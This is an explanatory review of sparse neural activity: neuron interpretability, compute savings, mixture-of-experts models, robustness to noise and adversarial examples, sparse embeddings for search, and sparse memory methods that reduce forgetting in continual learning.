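*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic) examines what neurons contribute instead of what makes them fire. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activity. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

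*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons closely tied to one concept consistently respond to others, though different concepts tended to produce different ranges of activity in the same neuron. This can be true alongside the earlier finding, despite the apparent conflict, because one concerns inputs and the other outputs. The "John" neuron would count as mixed when judged by its inputs but clean when judged by its outputs.

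The better test is whether a description of a neuron predicts when it fires. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that a second model given short descriptions of neurons could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons really are mixed. The usefulness of neurons also varies by task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

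The claim that neuron activity is also sparse is weaker. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small feed-forward blocks, or experts. When they silenced all but the strongest 7.8% of units in the chosen experts, the prediction error rose by only 2.9%. However, they left untouched one expert that is always on, and inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active units when that expert is included. In two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from sorting tokens into experts. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective.

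If each neuron in an ordinary network had one job, the network would come close to meeting one part of Numenta's definition, that every bit has a meaning. The evidence that neurons work this way has become fairly strong in a short time, though much of it comes from one company and from preliminary audits. Such a network's code would still be graded, with far more active elements than HTM uses. There could also still be superposition in the residual stream, where Linsefors expects it.

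### What sparse activity saves

The second half of T5-Base's feed-forward layer multiplies the output of each of 3,072 units by 768 weights, which takes about 2.4 million multiplications per token. Units that output zero can be skipped, so with 83 units active, about 64,000 multiplications would be enough.

The saving for a whole model is much smaller. According to *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), feed-forward layers account for about two thirds of the operations in the models studied, and the last multiplication in each layer accounts for about a third of that. Even if every hidden unit were zero, skipping that multiplication would save only 22% of the work. To skip more, a program must first calculate or predict which units will be silent.

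Actual time savings are smaller still. Li and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 that kept at most the 128 strongest units in each layer, and it ran about 10% faster on one of Google's chips. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* reports speedups of about 1.3 to 1.5 times from more recent methods for silencing weak units. Speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together, can give a fourfold speedup with no loss of quality.

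Graphics chips are built to multiply large solid blocks of numbers. They fetch neighbouring numbers from memory together and apply the same operation to many of them at once. Scattered zeros break up the blocks, and finding the zeros takes time.

Batching makes this worse. A chip normally processes many tokens together so that it can fetch each weight once for all of them, and it can skip a unit's weights only if the unit is inactive for every token in the batch. If each unit is active for 2.7% of tokens, independently, the chip can skip 97% of units for one token, 42% for a batch of 32, and 0.1% for a batch of 256. Uneven use of units raises the last two figures somewhat, but training batches contain many thousands of tokens. Zhu and colleagues give this as the reason that methods for skipping inactive units do not carry over to training.

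Zhu and colleagues use sparsity to save memory during training, which has to store each layer's activity for later use. Their method does all the arithmetic densely, then stores one bit per unit to mark whether it was active, followed by the values of the active units only. The row of bits is the same kind of binary code that HTM uses, with the strengths stored separately. When 90% of the values are zero, this takes about a sixth of the space. The method cut memory per token by about 30% in both of their models and added no more than 1% to the running time at practical text lengths.

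Other work, such as *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), adds a penalty on activity to gain speed during training. At the penalty strength the paper recommends, more than 30% of units stopped responding to any input. This did not obviously harm the model's performance, but it is another case of the problem of unused elements.

### Sparsity in blocks

Mixture-of-experts models avoid the problem of scattered zeros by switching large blocks of units on and off together. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each mixture-of-experts layer has 128 experts, and a small network called a router chooses eight of them for each token. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. Each expert's weights form a solid block, so a chip can group the tokens that go to the same expert and process them with ordinary dense arithmetic.

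Many of the largest recent models use this design, which makes it the most widespread form of sparse activity in AI. The list of chosen experts has the form of a small SDR, with 8 of 128 elements active and about 1.4 trillion possible sets per layer. However, later layers receive the experts' combined output, which is a dense vector, rather than the list.

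## Deep networks built to use sparse codes

Mixture-of-experts models switch units off mainly to save computation. Other designers impose sparse activity because they expect it to make networks more tolerant of noise, reduce the computation needed to search embeddings, or keep new learning from damaging what was learned before. They usually also change other things, such as layer size or the training method, so a better score doesn't by itself show that sparsity helped.

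### Random noise

Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, adapted HTM's spatial pooler for ordinary deep networks. They made three changes.

- Each unit in the hidden layer connects to a random 30% to 40% of the layer below.
- A k-winners-take-all rule replaces ReLU.
- Boosting favours units that have won less often than they should.

They trained the networks on clean MNIST digits, then tested them on digits with randomly chosen pixels made nearly white. The share of altered pixels ranged from 0% to 50% over 11 levels. The noise score is the number of correct answers across all levels, shown in the table as a percentage of the maximum. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters all over an image.

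| Network | Accuracy on clean digits | Noise score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, one convolutional layer | 99.1% | 68% |
| Sparse, one convolutional layer | 98.4% | 91% |
| Dense, two convolutional layers | 99.3% | 88% |
| Sparse, two convolutional layers | 99.1% | 94% |

The sparse networks were much better with one convolutional layer and somewhat better with two. Adding a second convolutional layer to the one-layer dense network helped almost as much as making it sparse.

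The dense and sparse networks also differed in size. In the versions with two convolutional layers, the sparse network had 64 filters in the second layer and the dense one had 30. In a more controlled test, Ahmad and Scheinkman kept the dense network's convolutional layers and made only its hidden layer sparse, which also reduced that layer from 1,000 units to 700. The noise score rose from 88% to 91%, about half the full gain.

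Sparse connections alone lowered the score. With ordinary ReLU activity in the hidden layer of the larger sparse network, the score was 93% when that layer's connections were dense and 64% when they were sparse. Ahmad and Scheinkman report the drop but do not explain it.

Their test on spoken digits is better evidence, because the dense and sparse networks had layers of the same size. They mixed white noise into the recordings, again at 11 levels. The sparse network gave 11,233 correct answers and the dense one 8,730, although their accuracy on clean recordings was almost the same. An even sparser network did worse than the first sparse one, with 10,752 correct answers.

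These results show that the sparse design tolerates random noise, but perhaps not for the reason Ahmad and Scheinkman give. They explain the results with the false-match formula, which gives tiny error rates when few elements are active. But their networks weren't very sparse. In the larger digit network, 100 of the 700 hidden units were active during training and 150 during testing. The "dense" networks used ReLU, which also sets many units to zero.

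A more certain difference is that the sparse layers always had the same number of active units. White pixels can raise the sums of many units at once, and ReLU then lets more units through, while k-winners-take-all keeps the number constant. If that constancy explains the gain, a network that always kept half of its units active might do nearly as well. Testing several fixed fractions on layers of the same size would show whether it does.

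The experiments also lack the most obvious comparison, a dense network trained on noisy examples. Ahmad and Scheinkman did try dropout, which turns off random units during training. It helped the dense digit networks only slightly and made the dense speech network worse.

### Noise chosen by an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Calculations based on random noise don't cover this case, because the false-match formula gives the share of all possible patterns that would cause an error, and an attacker searches for those patterns deliberately.

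Suppose two stored codes each have 20 of 1,024 elements active, with none in common, and codes count as a match if they share at least 10 active elements. Switching on 10 random inactive elements in one code would cause a false match with the other about 7 times in 10^19. An attacker who can see both codes can cause a false match every time by switching on 10 of the other's active elements.

Attackers usually alter the input rather than the code, but they have a similar advantage there. A colour photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a unit's weights on these numbers are all the same size, some positive and some negative. If every number moves up or down at random by the same small amount, the effects on the unit's sum mostly cancel. An attacker can instead move each number by that amount in the direction that raises the sum, which changes it about 55 times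 as much as a typical random change.

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, tested whether the rule could nevertheless serve as a defence. They replaced ReLU with k-winners-take-all in ResNet-18, a standard image network, keeping the strongest 10% or 20% of activations in each layer. Here are their CIFAR-10 results with 10% kept. Adversarial training means training the network on altered images.

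| Training | Activation | Clean images | Worst result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-winners-take-all | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-winners-take-all | 78.9% | 50.7% |

The defence improved accuracy under attack but made the network worse on clean images. Most of the protection came from adversarial training, which works with ReLU too.

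Xiao and colleagues attributed the gain to abrupt changes in the code. Most of the attacks follow the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. With k-winners-take-all, even a tiny change can replace some of the winners and make the output jump, so the gradient gives the attacker little useful guidance. This explanation is the opposite of the one for random noise, where the code is supposed to stay the same when the input changes a little.

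Hiding the gradient makes the altered images that fool the network harder to find, but doesn't remove them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tested the defence with stronger attacks. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), these tests showed that it was still vulnerable to attackers who can see inside the network. The attacks took 400 steps and used averaging to estimate the gradient. Averaging works for the same reason that one can find the slope of a staircase by comparing heights several stairs apart, even though each stair is flat.

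The k-winners-take-all defence is therefore poor evidence that sparse codes resist deliberate attacks. It also shows why a robustness score means little unless the attack is tailored to the network's design.

### Sparse embeddings for search

Sparse codes have done better in search, where a system finds the stored items most similar to a query. The experiments described earlier showed that search time depends mainly on the number of active elements. A fair test therefore compares a sparse code with both the full dense vector and a short dense vector that takes about as long to search.

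Wen and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on dense embeddings from an existing network, which they leave unchanged. The autoencoder keeps only the k largest elements of each code, and a second training objective makes the codes of different items easier to tell apart. Training on a dataset of 1.3 million images took about half an hour on one GPU.

The comparison is between codes with 32 active elements and the original text embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Each task's score is an average over three datasets.

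| Task | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts | 88.5 | 86.5 |
| Grouping similar texts | 56.0 | 55.2 |
| Finding relevant documents | 61.5 | 55.6 |

The sparse codes scored nearly as well as the dense ones on the first two tasks but six points lower on the third, the most important one for a search engine. The sparse search was about 38 times faster, judging by the measured times, although the figure given in the paper's text is 61.

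The usual way to shorten a dense embedding is Matryoshka training, which trains a network so that the first 8, 16 or 32 numbers of its embedding also work on their own. Wen and colleagues' text comparison with this method is unfair because the Matryoshka embeddings came from different models. Guo and colleagues used the same starting model and training data for every method. The full dense embedding scored 70.0 on average.

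| Numbers kept or elements active | Matryoshka | Sparse, Wen and colleagues | Sparse, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 61.9 | 66.7 | 68.1 |
| 16 | 51.9 | 62.8 | 65.8 |
| 2 | 33.8 | 44.3 | 58.4 |

Wen and colleagues' sparse codes did better than Matryoshka embeddings at every size, even though their method used no labelled examples and left the starting model unchanged, while Matryoshka training had labels and could adjust the whole model. This is good evidence that sparsity itself helps. A dense vector of two numbers places every text on the same two scales, whereas a sparse code with two active elements can use a different pair of scales for each text.

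At the most extreme setting, with only two active elements, the training method matters as much as the format. Guo and colleagues' version scored 14 points higher than the earlier one at this setting. About nine of those points came from using labelled examples and gradually reducing the number of active elements during training, and the other five came from retraining the whole model. With 64 active elements, all these changes together added only 1.4 points.

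Counting only active elements also understates the size of a sparse code, which has to record which elements are active as well as their strengths. Guo and colleagues' codes have up to 16,384 elements, so each position takes 14 bits. With 32 bits for each strength, 64 active elements take 2,944 bits, compared with 2,048 for a dense vector of 64 numbers. Even so, the sparse code scored 80.0 on classification and 47.9 on retrieval, compared with 74.8 and 46.1 for a Matryoshka vector of 128 numbers, which takes 4,096 bits.

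When Guo and colleagues compare methods at a fixed memory size, they don't count the bits needed to record which elements are active. They list a code with 64 active elements and one bit for the strength of each as taking 64 bits, but specifying which 64 of 16,384 elements are active takes at least 600 bits.

That one-bit code is close to a binary SDR. Reducing the strengths to one bit lowered its score from 80.0 to 74.1 on classification and from 47.9 to 40.3 on retrieval. The set of active elements therefore carries most of the useful information in these codes, but the strengths matter too.

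Sparse embeddings can also link two kinds of data. Wen and colleagues trained one shared sparse layer for images and captions, so the codes of a picture and its description overlap, unlike SDRs from separate encoders. In one direction of search between images and captions on a standard dataset, the original dense embeddings of 512 numbers ranked the correct match in the top five for 74% of queries. The sparse codes did so for 71% with 256 active elements and 63% with 64. Unused elements were a particular problem in this shared layer.

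Another family of sparse embeddings has one element for each token in a language model's vocabulary, so each active element has a readable meaning. This is close to Numenta's definition of an SDR. *LACONIC* (2026) describes a model of this type. Its small version averaged 57.6 on 14 search datasets, while SPLADE, a well-known earlier model, averaged 51.3. The larger version's index was 34.7 GiB, compared with 134.9 GiB for a dense model's, and the search ran on ordinary processors.

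The saving in storage is less impressive than it looks, because the dense figure assumes 32 bits for each of the 4,096 numbers that represent a passage, across the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO, a standard search dataset. Using 8 bits per number would reduce the total to about 34 GiB, usually with little loss of accuracy.

Dense search can also be slightly more accurate. *UEmbed* (2026) presents a model that produces both a sparse and a dense embedding, and its dense search did slightly better on the collection tested. The paper predicts that sparse search will become more attractive as collections grow, but leaves testing this to future work. It also combines the two scores in a weighted sum, which is an option for any system that can run both searches.

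### Why updating few units should reduce forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. Sparse activity should reduce it because training leaves a connection unchanged unless the units at both ends are active.

Suppose a layer has 10,000 units. If half are active for each input, two unrelated inputs share about 2,500 active units, so learning one disturbs much of what the network uses for the other. If only 10 are active, they share 0.01 units on average.

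This protection doesn't last if the codes are random. The chance that a particular unit stays inactive for M unrelated inputs is (1 − 10/10,000)^M, which is 37% after 1,000 inputs and 0.005% after 10,000. Training on 10,000 new images would therefore change almost every unit at least once, even though each image activates only 10 units.

Sparsity limits how many units change at each training step, but the encoding determines which ones. Lasting protection against forgetting requires similar inputs to share units and different tasks to use different ones. Training on ten thousand pictures of cats and dogs could then change the same few hundred units repeatedly without changing the units used for ships.

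### Learning pictures two classes at a time

In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) tested this on split CIFAR-10. The dataset's ten classes are split into five pairs, and a network learns one pair at a time without seeing the earlier ones again. At the end it has to choose among all ten classes. They trained for 2,000 passes through each pair to encourage forgetting.

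The network, called SDMLP, has one hidden layer of 10,000 units, of which 10 are active. Its input is a dense summary of each image, produced by a separate network that was trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and kept fixed during the test. SDMLP's hidden layer was also trained on ImageNet before the test.

| Method | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | 21% |
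| EWC, which slows changes to weights that mattered for earlier classes | 65% |
| SDMLP | 71% |
| Fly model | 82% |
| SDMLP with EWC | 86% |
| Training on all ten classes together | 93% |

A network that retained only the last pair could score at most 20%, so the ReLU network had forgotten nearly everything else. SDMLP retained far more, but EWC alone retained almost as much without sparse activity. Combining the two worked best, which suggests that they protect earlier learning in partly different ways.

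Bricken's 2025 thesis includes a chart of the same experiment, in which a network with the top-k rule but without the other changes did poorly. SDMLP adds several rules, and Bricken and colleagues say that all the components they took from Kanerva's memory are necessary.

- *Equal lengths.* Inputs and weight vectors all have length 1, and units have no bias. A unit can't win simply because it has large weights or a high starting value, so more units take part in learning.
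- *Positive weights.* Connections can excite a unit but not inhibit it.
- *A gradual start.* All units are active at first, and the number of winners falls to 10 during the early training on ImageNet. Without this, many units would never win, and new classes would have to share the few that did.
- *Subtraction.* Each winner's activity falls by the activity of the strongest loser. Winners that barely beat the losers therefore contribute little to the output and change little.
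- *No momentum.* Many training methods keep a running average of recent changes and go on applying it. This alters units that are now silent, which defeats the purpose of sparse updates.

The last rule shows how easily an ordinary training method can cancel the benefit of sparsity. It applies to any network with sparse activity, including mixture-of-experts models.

The experiment makes forgetting easier to avoid than it would be in a network that had to learn everything, because the encoder that summarizes the images is frozen and does the hardest part of the task. A program could store the average summary for each class and label a new image by the nearest average. Learning new classes would not change the averages already stored, whatever order the classes came in. The main comparison doesn't include a baseline like this, so it doesn't show how much a sparse hidden layer adds to a good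 frozen encoder.

### Flies and dendrites

In 2021, Yang Shen, Sanjoy Dasgupta and Saket Navlakha published the fly model shown in the table. It uses the fly's smell circuit described earlier, with 32 of 10,000 units active in the split CIFAR-10 test. When the model learns an example, it changes only the connections from the active units to the output for the correct class.

Two features of this design prevent forgetting even without sparse codes. The random connections never change, so the code for an old image stays the same, and learning about ships doesn't change the connections to the output for cats. Sparse codes still help by keeping the outputs from responding to the wrong images. The fly model also made only one pass through each pair of classes, compared with 2,000 for SDMLP, so its higher score doesn't show that its codes are better.

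In 2022, Abhiram Iyer and colleagues at Numenta tried another way to assign different units to different tasks. Each unit in their network has several artificial dendrites, which compare their weights with a context signal. The dendrite with the best match strengthens or weakens the unit's response before the k-winners-take-all rule picks which units stay active. Two tasks can then use different units even if their inputs look alike.

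This directly addresses the weakness of plain top-k, but much of the benefit comes from the context signal, which carries information about the current task. A system with that information could also avoid forgetting by keeping a separate small network for each task, though the sparse version has the advantage that related tasks can share some units. Measuring what sparsity contributes would require a comparison with a dense network given the same context signal.

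### Sparse memory in language models

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. It replaces one of the model's 22 feed-forward layers with a memory of one million slots, each with a learned key and value. For each token, the layer makes four queries, finds the 32 best-matching keys for each query, and combines their values. At most 128 slots, or about 0.01%, are active for a token. As in Kanerva's memory, a dense input selects a sparse set of locations with dense contents.

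The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts, one after another, using several paraphrases of each. They then measured how much its score dropped on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions. LoRA is a common method that freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices.

| Method | Drop on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| Training all weights | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

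The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. But sparse access to the memory did not fully explain why the model forgot less. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot the model had read for a batch of text, it learned about as well but forgot more. Some slots help with grammar or common knowledge, and the model uses them for almost any text.

Their solution was to update only the 500 slots that were most specific to the new text. The score for slot i is

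(share of the batch's reads that went to slot i) × log((B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1))

where B is the number of background batches, here 1,000 samples of general text, and bᵢ is the number of those batches that read slot i. If two slots each receive 1% of the reads, but one appears in 999 background batches and the other in nine, the second scores about 4,600 times higher. Search engines have long used the same formula, TF-IDF, to find words that are distinctive of a document.

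One of the facts was that the cat in the British comedy *Rising Damp* is called Vienna. The question and all its paraphrases had 169 slots in common, and training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. Across facts, the shared set typically had 100 to 500 slots. The shared set resembles an SDR for a fact, since many slots contribute to the answer and a small part of the set is enough to produce it.

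The comparison with the other methods isn't perfectly controlled. The memory model did better on the held-out questions before the new training began, and Lin and colleagues trained the sparse method with SGD and the others with AdamW, a more complex optimiser. They chose the better optimiser for each method, and the sparse method still forgot less when all three used AdamW. The other two methods forgot less with SGD than with AdamW, but they also learned less. The best evidence is the comparison within the memory model, where changing only the choice of slots changed how much it forgot.

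Facts are also an easy case, because a model can look them up in an external database without any training. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this. They hope the method will extend to skills such as coding, where looking things up is less useful, but they have not tested that yet.

Two follow-ups in 2026 added sparse memories to an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feed-forward layers with sparse memories, then trained the new parts on general conversations to repair the damage from the replacement. The sparse method then learned new facts quickly. Training all the weights for the same number of steps taught the model little and made it worse at mathematics, so it was a weak baseline. They also tried a second formula for choosing slots, which compares how often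 each slot is used on the new text and on the background text. This formula reduced forgetting on one set of facts and increased it slightly on another.

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, compared two designs, one in which the memory replaces the old layers and one in which it is added alongside them. They trained on four-choice medical exam questions and measured forgetting with trivia questions and perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Each update changed at most 512 of the 16,384 slots in each memory. The table shows the results with the second formula.

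| Method | Medical exam | Trivia | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Memory added | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Memory in place of old layers | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Training all weights | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The added memory caused almost no forgetting, but the model learned only about half as much as with LoRA. When the memory replaced the old layers, the same sparse updates came with a large loss in performance, probably because removing those layers had already damaged the model. The choice of slots mattered again, as the added memory raised the exam score by only 0.2 points with TF-IDF.

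Gupta and colleagues say they haven't separated the effect of sparse updates from that of the earlier training that prepared the memory. Another problem is that a method that learns less will often forget less, whether or not it is sparse. Lin and colleagues addressed this by trying many settings of each method, and the sparse one forgot less for the same amount learned. A similar check on the medical questions would be to stop training LoRA when it reached 36.9% and compare the forgetting at that point.
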